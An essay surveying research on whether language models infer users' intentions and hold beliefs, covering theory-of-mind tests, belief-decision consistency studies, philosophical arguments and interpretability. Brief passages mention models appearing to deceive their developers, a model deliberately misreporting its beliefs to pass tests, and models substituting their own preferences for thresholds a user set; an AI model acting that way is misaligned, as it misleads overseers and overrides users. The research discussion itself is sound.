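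People find it hard to keep such possibilities in mind. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk suggest that people may be unable to avoid imagining the chimpanzee's mind as like their own. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) surveyed two decades of research and concluded that it had made no substantial progress. Ten years later, Call and Tomasello were more optimistic. They thought that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but probably don't understand false beliefs.

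A promising answer to the logical problem is to make the animal rely on its own experience of seeing. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) let some apes explore an opaque barrier and others explore one that looked much the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All the apes then watched the same video, in which an actor saw an object go under one of two identical boxes and then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the object moved to the other box and then disappeared. According to Medical News Today, only the apes that had explored the opaque barrier looked in advance towards the box where the actor would mistakenly search.

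The two groups saw the same behaviour on the screen, so a rule that uses only visible behaviour would predict the same looks from both. The apes must also have used their own experience behind the barrier. This makes behaviour reading a less natural explanation, but a critic could still propose a rule that doesn't mention seeing, such as "individuals behind that barrier don't respond to what happens on the other side". *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs didn't make the corresponding inference.

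The same logical problem arises for language models, with words in place of behaviour, because a model has access to a user's mind only through text. It might infer an intention from the text and choose a reply that serves it, or it might go straight from the text to the kind of reply that usually follows. A good test would work as the barrier did, keeping the user's message the same while introducing something new that changes what he wants. For example, the user could say at the start of one conversation that "make it warm" will mean an icy letter, and at the start of another that it will mean a short one. The model could not then produce the right letter by relying on a stored link between warmth and thanks.

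### One intention in different words

Most tests of whether models understand users are less elaborate. Kunievsky and Evans point out in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2026) that a sensible answer doesn't show whether a model inferred what the user meant. They propose that a model understands an intention if it gives the same range of answers, with the same probabilities, to messages that express the same intention, however the user words them, and responds differently to messages that express different intentions.

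Real models never meet these conditions exactly, so Kunievsky and Evans measure how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the user's intention, how much comes from the wording, and how much is unexplained. Suppose the user asks how many days it will take to write his handover notes. Two wordings of the question about three projects get average answers of 10 and 12 days, and two wordings about six projects get 20 and 22. The averages for the two intentions are 11 and 21, which have a variance of 25. Each wording's average differs from its intention's average by one day, which adds a variance of 1. If he sends the same message many times, the answers have a variance of 4. The total is 30, so the intention accounts for 25/30, or 83%, of the variation, the wording accounts for 3%, and the remaining 13% is unexplained.

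They used questions like this about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social plans, in which they could change a detail to produce twelve different intentions. They made ten wordings of each question by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning had stayed the same. They asked five models from the Llama and Gemma families every version 25 times each, and collected about 1.8 million answers.

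In the two smallest models, the intention accounted for only about 20% of the variation, compared with about 50% in the three larger ones. But the larger models were also more sensitive to wording, and a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did nearly as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. Kunievsky and Evans warn that the models differ in training as well as size, and that no model was best on every topic. All five were much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so we can infer little from the percentages about what current assistants can do.

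The test rules out one simple explanation of success, that a model responds mainly to the style of a message. But an intention, as the test defines it, involves much less than the intention of the user with the resignation letter. Kunievsky and Evans define an intention by the answers it calls for. On their definition, someone who asks for a 1 or a 0 to predict a coin toss has the same intention as someone who asks for a 1 or a 0 to predict whether a random number is positive, because both questions call for an even split. In the experiments, a new intention usually meant a new number in the question, so a spreadsheet with a good interface would get a perfect score, although nobody would say it knows why the user is asking.

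They also score consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that misread every message in the same way could do well. Treating differences in wording as irrelevant isn't always right, either. If the user says he wants to "get out of there" rather than "move on", the difference may be evidence about how he wants to leave.

### Goals that the user left out

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models can find goals that a user never mentioned. They introduce the problem with a man who asks a bank's chatbot to pay his rent. He assumes that it will schedule the payment for the end of the month on his credit card. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from his current account and leaves him overdrawn. It carried out his request, but he didn't get what he wanted because he was wrong about how it would make the payment.

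The experiment used 500 planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and operating satellites. Each puzzle had between two and six goals, and the model was given only some of them. In a block puzzle, for instance, the user might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's hand, but mention only the first goal. The model was also given the true starting position, the starting position the user wrongly believed in, and the steps the user expected the robot to take. It had to infer the user's other goals from this information.

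None of the models asked the user anything unless Sikes and Sreedharan told them to. In a second round, each model wrote questions, got answers from another language model that knew the goals, and tried again. The table shows how often two of the models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, named all the hidden goals and no others.

| Type of puzzle | Gemma, before questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, before questions | Qwen, after questions |
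|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Making sandwiches | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Delivering packages | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Directing rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Operating satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Gemma improved on every type of puzzle, most of all with blocks, but Qwen gained little and sometimes got worse. This may be partly because the replies to its questions encouraged Qwen to guess too much. The share of its answers that included goals the user didn't have rose from 11% before it asked questions to 36% afterwards.

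The improvements are also less informative than they look, because Sikes and Sreedharan report that the model playing the user often just listed the goals, so the other model only had to copy them. At other times it gave false or confusing answers. The scores from before the questions are better evidence about inference. Because the experimenters chose the goals at random, the models also couldn't rely on what people usually want in such situations, as they could with a resignation letter. But random goals, such as having block 3 on block 4, serve no further purpose, so a model that does poorly here might still be good at inferring ordinary human purposes, which tend to fit together.

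*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more natural requests. For example, someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. The assistant first estimates how far the user's need goes beyond his literal question, then decides how many facts to look up. On 100 such questions, the share of unstated needs covered by its answers was 0.07 higher than for an assistant that looked things up without this estimate. But a version that used the estimate only to limit the number of lookups did better than the full system, which also suggested what to look up. Noticing that the user might want more than he said therefore helped, but the details of the inferred need seem to have contributed little.

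### False-belief stories for language models

Researchers began giving language models psychologists' tests in earnest in 2023. Tiehen recounts the main results in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a modern version of the Sally-Anne story, in which Alice saves a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly said that Alice would look in the original folder. Michal Kosinski used a wider range of false-belief tasks and reported that GPT-4 did as well as six-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to produce better text.

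Tomer Ullman showed how fragile such a success could be by testing GPT-3.5, an earlier model, on slightly altered stories. In one familiar story, a woman finds a closed bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and she believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent. A person would say that she can now see the popcorn, but the model, which had apparently learned how such stories usually end, still said that she believed the bag was full of chocolate.

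Later studies took this into account and used new material. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that the best models matched or outperformed people on every kind of test in the study except recognising when someone has said something tactless by mistake. Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) tested models and human adults on chains of mental states, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe. With six links, GPT-4 answered 93% of questions correctly and the adults 82%.

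The failures Ullman found are therefore evidence about GPT-3.5, not about language models in general. But his other objection, which Tiehen also takes up, applies even to a model that gets every answer right. Psychologists validated these tests on people. When a child passes one, they have independent reasons to think the child did it by considering what Sally believes. They don't have the same reasons for a language model. For example, a six-link chain may be hard for people mainly because they lose track of it, and a model that can look back at every word of the question doesn't have that difficulty.

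### Saying what someone knows and acting on it

A more demanding test checks whether a model uses what it says about someone's mind. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote over a thousand very short stories in which a person doesn't know something important. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about each story. For this one, they are: Is Mary aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she paid for them, was that reasonable?

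Anyone who knows that Mary is unaware of the mould should find it easy to predict that she will pay and to judge that paying is reasonable. Most of the models reliably said that she was unaware, but GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly in only 49.5% of the stories and judged it correctly in only 15.3%.

The last figure is well below the 50% or so that guessing between two answers would produce, so GPT-4o must have been using some information, most likely the fact about the mould. Its answers treated Mary as though she knew what the reader knows, which is the same mistake young children make about Sally's marble. Yet when asked directly, GPT-4o answered that she didn't know.

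Some of the failure may come from the question "Was that reasonable?", which could mean reasonable given what Mary knew or reasonable given that the crisps were mouldy. The high scores on awareness may also be misleading, because something is hidden from the person in every story, so a model could score well by always answering "no". But when the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about awareness and told it to think about the person's mental state before answering, its scores rose to 93.5% for behaviour and 94.7% for judgement. It could interpret the questions correctly and work out what an unaware person would do, but it didn't do so without this help.

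These results separate the ability to judge whether someone is aware of something from the ability to use that judgement to predict what they will do. A false-belief test doesn't distinguish the two. A state that only affects the model's answer to "is she aware?" has very little response breadth. On most representationalist views, it isn't a belief that Mary is unaware, because such a belief would also guide the model's predictions about her. Once the words "Mary is not aware of the mould" are in the conversation, they can influence everything the model writes next, much as a written list of steps can keep a programming assistant to its plan. The model is then at least a little closer to having the belief, although its predictions depend partly on a sentence in the conversation.

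Suppose the assistant correctly tells the user's sister that the user doesn't know his contract requires eight weeks' notice. She then asks whether he will turn up for work on 1 July. If the assistant says yes, because his notice won't have run out, it has made the same mistake as GPT-4o. A person who really believed that the user didn't know about the notice period would expect him to stay at home.

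In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Psychologists can usually test the first in people and assume the second, because someone who knows that her opponent is about to play rock will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this consistency in language models, so we can learn little from a test of prediction alone about how a model will treat a new partner.

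In one study, language models played repeated games against very simple partners, including some that made the same move every time. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has faced rock twenty times in a row should be able to predict rock and play paper. Many of the open models tested were good at predicting their partner's move but failed to take advantage of the prediction.

A model could predict its partner's moves perfectly and still fail to use those predictions when choosing its own. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays rock, playing paper every time would score 100 points in 100 rounds. A model that predicted rock every time but chose its own moves at random would score about 0, no better than a player who had never noticed the pattern.

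The models may have known what was coming but not wanted to win, or they may have followed the usual advice to be unpredictable in this game. Telling a model to win doesn't rule out these explanations, because it may not treat the instruction as a goal. But a prediction that doesn't affect what a system does, even when it matters to the task, isn't playing the role of a belief. A model can also play well without predicting anything. If it repeats whatever won last time, it will soon play paper on every round. This is why Riemer and colleagues deny that predicting well guarantees playing well, or the reverse.

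Both studies tested models that are now old. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them some of the help that GPT-4o needed, so they may do much better. The comparison is still useful because GPT-4o's answers to the first question about Mary, taken alone, would have made it appear to understand her almost perfectly.

### Passing without a causal theory of other minds

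In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of AI*, Tiehen argues that no standard language model has a theory of mind, however well it does on tests. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together and knowing what would happen if someone intervened. His example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain. Economists found that rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had held prayers for it within the past month. Droughts led people to pray, and droughts in that region also tended to end in rain, so the economists don't think the prayers caused the rain.

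Seeing the people of Murcia pray is therefore a good reason to expect rain, even though praying wouldn't help someone who wants a match rained off. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) can be higher than P(rain) even if P(rain | do(prayer)) is not, where "do" means that someone brings the prayer about rather than just observing it. Pearl holds that working out probabilities with "do" from probabilities without it requires some causal assumptions. Standard language models learn from statistics about text and have no such assumptions built in, so Tiehen concludes that they can't learn about causes.

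He then argues that a theory of mind is a theory about causes, because understanding belief and desire includes knowing that together they cause people to act. If models can't understand causes, they can't understand beliefs, desires or intentions. Tiehen claims only that models have no beliefs or intentions about mental states, not that they have none at all. On his view, the assistant might believe that the notice period is eight weeks but couldn't believe that the user wants a reference. He also concludes that models can't make assertions, because he thinks asserting something involves intending to affect what the listener believes.

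He still has to explain the high test scores. Children have to infer other people's mental states, because they can't see them. A model reads sentences such as "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", where the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying". It can learn how words like "believes" and "wants" are used with other words, and use that to answer questions about Sally. This is the logical problem again, and it applies particularly well to language models. Almost every test of a language model mentions mental states by name, whereas Kano's apes watched a silent actor.

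Tiehen supports this explanation by arguing that a theory of mind is so useful that anything with one should use it all the time. If language models had one, they should be lying, pleading, making threats and asking unprompted questions to get what they want, and he finds very little evidence that they do. He accepts that regular deception would be better evidence of a theory of mind than any test score, and says that experiments in which models appear to deceive their developers deserve further study.

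Critics can question Tiehen's account of what models learn from. The church records contain only dates of prayers and rainfall, but models also train on explanations, reports of experiments, and advice about what will happen if you shout at your manager. The people who wrote this text put some of their causal knowledge into it. Tiehen would presumably answer that a system with no idea of causation can't understand the word "cause", however often the word appears in its training text.

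Posttraining offers a better reply to Pearl's argument. When developers train a model on ratings of its responses, the model's own words affect the ratings. This is much closer to intervening than to observing, so Pearl's argument doesn't show that a model couldn't learn how its words affect people, and the claim that models can't learn about causes at all would need a different argument. None of this shows that models do learn how their words affect people, let alone that they represent the beliefs and desires through which the words take effect.

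The argument from behaviour is also weaker than it looks, because someone may understand other people very well and have no wish to manipulate them, and developers train assistants not to manipulate people. None of the models in Sikes and Sreedharan's first experiment asked questions. This is perhaps stronger evidence, since an assistant that wanted to help and knew it was missing something would have a reason to ask. But training could explain this too, if raters tend to prefer an immediate answer.

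### Accuracy and the four claims

Accuracy at predicting what people want supports only the first of the four claims about the letter, that the assistant's output fits the user's intention, and only for intentions like those in the test. For example, an assistant's consistent answers to reworded questions about travel times give little reason to expect it to notice that a retiring engineer doesn't want to thank anybody.

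When researchers also rule out simpler explanations by changing the wording, giving the user false beliefs or inventing new conventions, their results begin to support the second claim, that an internal state carries information about the user's intention and helps to produce the reply. They still need to look inside the model to confirm it.

A high score alone doesn't settle the third claim, that the assistant believes something about the user. GPT-4o's answers about Mary show why. It could say what she didn't know and then predict her behaviour as if she knew it. A high score also doesn't support the fourth claim, that the assistant intends to help, because a con artist or someone with no interest in the user could pass every test described here.

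## Experiments on whether one belief predicts many decisions

GPT-4o's inconsistency about Mary appeared only when researchers compared its answers to different questions. Likewise, a belief about the user who is resigning should show up across the model's decisions, from the tone of his letter to which draft it bets he will send.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a measurement. If a model acts as if it holds a belief about some unknown fact, its degree of belief, a single hidden number between 0 and 1, should account for its answers to many differently worded questions about that fact. An observer who infers this number from some of the answers should then be able to predict the others. Interpretationists ask for this kind of evidence.

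### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify which of them are secretly werewolves. In the third, it read the materials for a social science experiment and judged which of two groups gave the higher average answer.

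The model gave 16 outputs for each case. Three were reports of how likely the fact was: a probability, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen were decisions between two options. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the remaining twelve described what was at stake in one of three ways:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
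- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point if not.

These are the same decision for anyone who only wants the best average result. At a probability of 20%, the bet breaks even, because on average it wins 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points and loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points. Smolin and Wilder used four such sets, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

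They fitted their statistical model to most of the cases and tested it on the fifth set aside. For each test case, they inferred the hidden number from the three reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. This procedure is close to the change-of-goal test for decoupled representation, with the instructions supplying the goals.

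### Why the link has to be simple

One number can encode any pattern of decisions if the link between the number and the decisions is flexible enough. Thirteen decisions between two options can come out in 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, so someone could number the patterns from 1 to 8,192 and describe any model's decisions about a patient with one number. That number would work like an entry in Block's table of conversations, and it need not be related to how likely the patient is to be sick. Wilder similarly says in a blog post that any behaviour can be rationalised by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences.

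Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only links that make sense for a belief. A higher degree of belief that the patient is sick must make the model more likely to screen, so a model that screened patients at 10% and 40% but not at 20% would fit badly. The probability that the model states must also match the hidden number on average. In their main analysis each decision has its own settings, but for a harder test they use one formula for all the decisions that specify a threshold, costs or a bet:

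logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here z is the degree of belief and τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number α measures a general inclination to act, and β measures how sharply behaviour changes around the threshold.

Suppose that α = 0, β = 4 and z = 0.4. If the instructions imply a threshold of 1/3, then:

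logit Pr(act) = 4 × [logit(0.4) − logit(1/3)] ≈ 4 × (−0.405 + 0.693) ≈ 1.15

The probability of acting is then 1/(1 + e^−1.15), or about 0.76. At a threshold of 2/3, which is higher than any in the experiment, the same calculation gives 4 × (−0.405 − 0.693) ≈ −4.39, and the probability of acting falls to about 0.01. With β = 1 the two probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.25, so the same change in the instructions would reduce the probability much less.

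Smolin and Wilder checked whether a link this simple was too restrictive by allowing a more flexible curve, and then a second hidden number. Neither noticeably improved the predictions.

### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases in which the model had answered differently and counting how often the prediction ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. The weaker models became more likely to act as the hidden number rose, but only gradually and with a lot of noise, whereas the strongest models followed something close to a rule of acting whenever the number passed a fixed cut-off.

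In the harder test, the observer predicted answers to a kind of question that had not been used to fit the formula. For example, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to thresholds and costs and used it to predict bets, or fitted it to kidney disease and Werewolf and used it to predict decisions about social science experiments. They also changed the framing and the domain together. The predictions for the most capable models still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60–80% of the variation, while those for weaker models got considerably worse. A rule such as "recommend screening for older patients" could explain successful predictions about kidney disease but would not help predict how a model votes in Werewolf.

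An observer can predict a strong model's decisions well just by asking it for a probability. For the best models, this one answer gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the observer could get from all the other answers together. It predicted weak models' decisions much less well. Weak models also set different thresholds for equivalent decisions, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under either of the other descriptions. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. The strongest models showed little of it, and their thresholds were closest to those in the instructions.

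The strong models' scores call for caution because almost all of the prompts told the model to write out its reasoning first. It may have written "about 25%" and then compared that figure with the threshold. In that case, some of its consistency depends on words in the conversation, as GPT-4o's did when researchers reminded it of its own answer about Mary. That needn't matter to an interpretationist, but a representationalist would want to know what produced the 25%.

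Also, the same answer about the unknown fact always favored acting. In the kidney cases, a model that thought disease more likely had more reason to say yes to all thirteen decisions, so the hidden number might partly measure how alarming a patient's profile looks. The strongest models' thresholds are evidence against this, because alarm alone probably wouldn't put them near 10% when the instructions implied 10% and near 33% when they implied 33%. Bets that pay out if the patient is healthy would test this more directly.

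### Models that bet against their own estimates

Other researchers have found large mismatches between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then showed them the odds on a prediction market and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market gives it 55%. No model chose the side its own estimate favoured in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of theirs. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the calculation.

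However, each model's bets were fairly consistent with one another. When Pal and colleagues changed what the model was supposed to maximise, the directions of its bets before and after the change were about 85–90% correlated. So something stable other than the stated estimate was guiding the bets. It could have been a different degree of belief, or a habit such as following the market. A sensible forecaster might also change her mind after seeing the market's odds, although the prompt told the models to bet in line with their beliefs.

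Pal and colleagues also tested whether models revise their estimates by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks it 50% likely that the user wants to part on good terms, and he then asks how to thank a colleague. If he is three times as likely to ask this when he wants to part on good terms as when he doesn't, the estimate should rise to 75%. In the experiment, each model used some of a patient's measurements to estimate the probability that the patient had diabetes, then estimated it again after seeing the rest. It also estimated how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, so Pal and colleagues could calculate what its second estimate should have been. The most consistent model's answers were off by the equivalent of about 24 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the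 estimates made with more information predicted the diagnosis worse than those made with less.

They found that models were more consistent when a user challenged an answer. A consistent model should be more likely to abandon answers it is less confident in. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. A small Llama model scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions by one measure of confidence, because it was more likely to abandon answers it was more confident in.

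Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. They reason that a stated belief should reflect all the information the model has that is relevant to its decision. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% probability of disease, but diagnoses disease in only some of them and is right more often than chance. Its diagnoses must have used information about those patients that the 30% left out.

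All four models failed this test on all four sets of medical cases, but some failures were small. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and cases, the decisions were compatible with the rule that a higher stated probability never makes a model less inclined to act on it.

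The stated probabilities did worse when Yamin and colleagues compared them with each other. The overall probability that a patient is sick should equal the average of the probabilities for, say, smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those whose decisions best fitted their stated beliefs didn't necessarily follow it more closely. People break the rules of probability in similar ways, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*.

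Breaking these rules doesn't always make a model less effective. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways a model can take account of evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others relied on learned rules of thumb and often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places, so updating it correctly can lead to worse answers.

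### Whether these results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Pal and colleagues treat the model's answer to one question as its belief and test whether its bets match, while Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as a noisy sign of the belief and test whether the answers are correlated. A model that says 60% and turns down a bet at 2:1 odds has broken a rule of rational choice. But if it always turns down such bets until its stated probability reaches 80%, an observer can learn this threshold and predict its choices.

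The Bayes' theorem tests measure whether a model's probabilities stay consistent with each other as evidence comes in. This is separate from whether a belief guides its decisions, since someone can have a belief that guides her decisions and still be bad at revising it.

The studies used different models too. The most advanced models Pal and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Smolin and Wilder also found plenty of outward inconsistency in weaker models. But age and size may not fully explain the inconsistency, since Pal and colleagues report mismatches even in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the same tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise finds that models in strategic games don't make full use of estimates they have already stated. Repeating Pal and colleagues' betting experiment with newer models would help show how much age and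 size matter.

Some mismatches may come from desires rather than beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites further work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to use their own preferences instead of those a user specified. If an assistant estimates a 5% chance of disease and recommends screening, even though the user set a threshold of 20%, it may believe its estimate but care more than the user does about missing a sick patient.

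These studies therefore don't refute the claim that strong models act as if they have degrees of belief, at least in Smolin and Wilder's three domains. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model acts on the probability it states, or that all its probabilities are coherent with one another.

### The weights, the conversation or the persona

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that beliefs elicited from the same model in different conversations often break basic rules of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue. If each conversation is a separate believer, a disagreement between conversations is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people.

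In a branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave 30 cases from each domain to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then continued each line of reasoning five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between lines of reasoning, and the rest came from differences among answers that followed the same line. Suppose one line of reasoning about a Werewolf player leads to answers of 20% and 40%, and another leads to 40% and 60%. The lines average 30% and 50%, each 10 points from the overall average of 40%. Each answer is also 10 points from its own line's average, so the two sources contribute equally to the variation.

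In a second version, the model answered all 16 questions after each of 20 lines of reasoning. An observer could predict its answers to some extent using evidence from a different line of reasoning about the same case, but evidence from the same line was generally better. So some of what guides the model's answers is common to all its conversations, presumably because they share the same weights, and some is specific to each conversation. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) adds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same clear question repeatedly, though models fine-tuned on a narrow task often do.

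Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the thing that would have a language model's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers looks for a single system that processes what the user types and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, appears to have coherent beliefs and desires, and actually has them. He rejects the model, meaning the abstract function that the weights define, partly because it behaves very differently in different contexts and doesn't change during a conversation. A particular computer doesn't meet his criteria either, because one conversation may move between data centres and one machine may handle many conversations at once.

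Chalmers favours the "thread", the sequence of processing that carries a conversation forward even if the provider switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to treat one model's run through one conversation as a distinct candidate for a mind, which ends when the model changes. The new model gets only the transcript and must build its own internal states from it. If the provider switched models while the assistant was revising the user's letter, Chalmers would say the user was still talking to the same thing. Beckmann and Butlin would say a second believer had taken over, even if it worked out from the transcript that the user wants a reference.

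They also take seriously two views based on personas, by which they mean stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. A user can sometimes trick a model into dropping its persona mid-conversation, and the beliefs that predicted its earlier replies may then predict little. On one view, the believer is the persona within a single conversation, while on the other it is the persona across all conversations where the model adopts it.

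The branching experiment can't show which of these views is right, because it never changed the model or the persona partway through. But it suggests testing them by measuring how well answers from one candidate predict answers from another. The weights alone are an unlikely candidate when the belief is about what this particular user wants. They may store a lot about people who resign, but unless he appears in the training data, the model learns about him only from the conversation and any notes it has kept.

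### Applying the design to what a user wants

Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful idea for predicting what capable models do. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Yamin and colleagues similarly say that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

In decision theory, "belief" is also an ordinary term for an agent's probability distribution. In Jessica Hullman's satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker who uses the word about language models gets so many objections that she switches to "risk representations" and then "pseudo-probability vectors", without satisfying anyone. The technical sense is enough for Smolin and Wilder's purposes, but it does not settle the philosophical question.

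None of the domains concerns what the user wants. Werewolf comes closest, because the model has to work out something a player is hiding, but that is the player's role in the game. The prompts also supply the goals for most of the decisions, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of what the model itself desires or intends.

Researchers could adapt the design by collecting several hundred messages from people who are leaving a job and asking each person separately whether they want to stay on good terms with their employer. The model would see only the message. It would estimate the probability that this user does, and then make decisions that depend on it:

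- include a line of thanks if the probability is at least 20%;
- decide whether to include one, given that leaving out thanks he wants is four times as bad as including thanks he doesn't want;
- accept a bet that wins 4 points if he sends the courteous draft and loses 1 point if he sends the blunt one;
- advise his employer whether to offer him a reference or extra pay in return for finishing the handover.

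The sample would need many people like the retiring engineer. Otherwise a rule about resignation letters could predict most of the answers, and the hidden number might only measure how formal the message sounds. Some decisions should also reverse the usual direction, such as a bet that pays if the user sends the blunt draft, so that a general leaning towards politeness isn't mistaken for a belief. The bets would need careful design, because a user may want to stay on good terms and still send the blunt letter in anger.

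Researchers could then infer the number from the drafting decisions and use it to predict the advice to the employer. If such predictions were accurate for new users and new kinds of decision, and more accurate than predictions from rules about genre and tone, an interpretationist would have good reason to say that the model believes something about what each user wants. A representationalist would still want evidence from inside the model.

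## Evidence from inside language models

Smolin and Wilder's bets were imaginary, since a language model can't spend its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this undermines the usual ways of finding out what someone believes, such as letting her choose between winning a dollar if one thing is true and winning a dollar if another is. But they point out that researchers who have a model's weights can read every number inside it, change any of them, and run the model again from exactly the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

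### Reading a state and changing it

A probe's only input is a model's activations. To look for a belief about references, researchers could collect several hundred messages from people who are resigning, half of whom want to keep a reference. They would run each message through the model, record its activations just before it replies, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They would then test the probe on new messages.

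If the probe does well, the activations carry information about what the user wants. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this by how much knowing a state R reduces uncertainty about a feature z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about z for someone who doesn't know R, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty for someone who does. With half the users in each group, H(z) is 1 bit. If the probe is right about 90% of the users in each group, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about what the user wants.

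This is easy to achieve, because the model computes its activations from the user's message. Almost anything the message reveals will leave some trace in them, whether or not the model uses it. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone using it to find a street. Yetman therefore adds three conditions. The system must be able to use the information, doing so must help it behave in a way that keeps working when circumstances change slightly, and the state carrying the information must help cause that behaviour. A probe's accuracy is not evidence that any of these conditions is met.

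Steering can provide some of this evidence. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a feature, add some of it while the model runs, and see how the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known case from Anthropic, where researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text mentioning it in any of several languages. Only that bridge produced the strongest activations, so the feature didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, and even named it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

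Steering shows that later stages of the model respond to changes along a direction, but a large change can put the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Researchers can also remove or reverse the information, and a model that relies on it should then do worse. If the model does just as well, this may only mean that another mechanism does the same job. Beckmann and Queloz think such parallel mechanisms are one reason why any understanding these models have is very different from ours.

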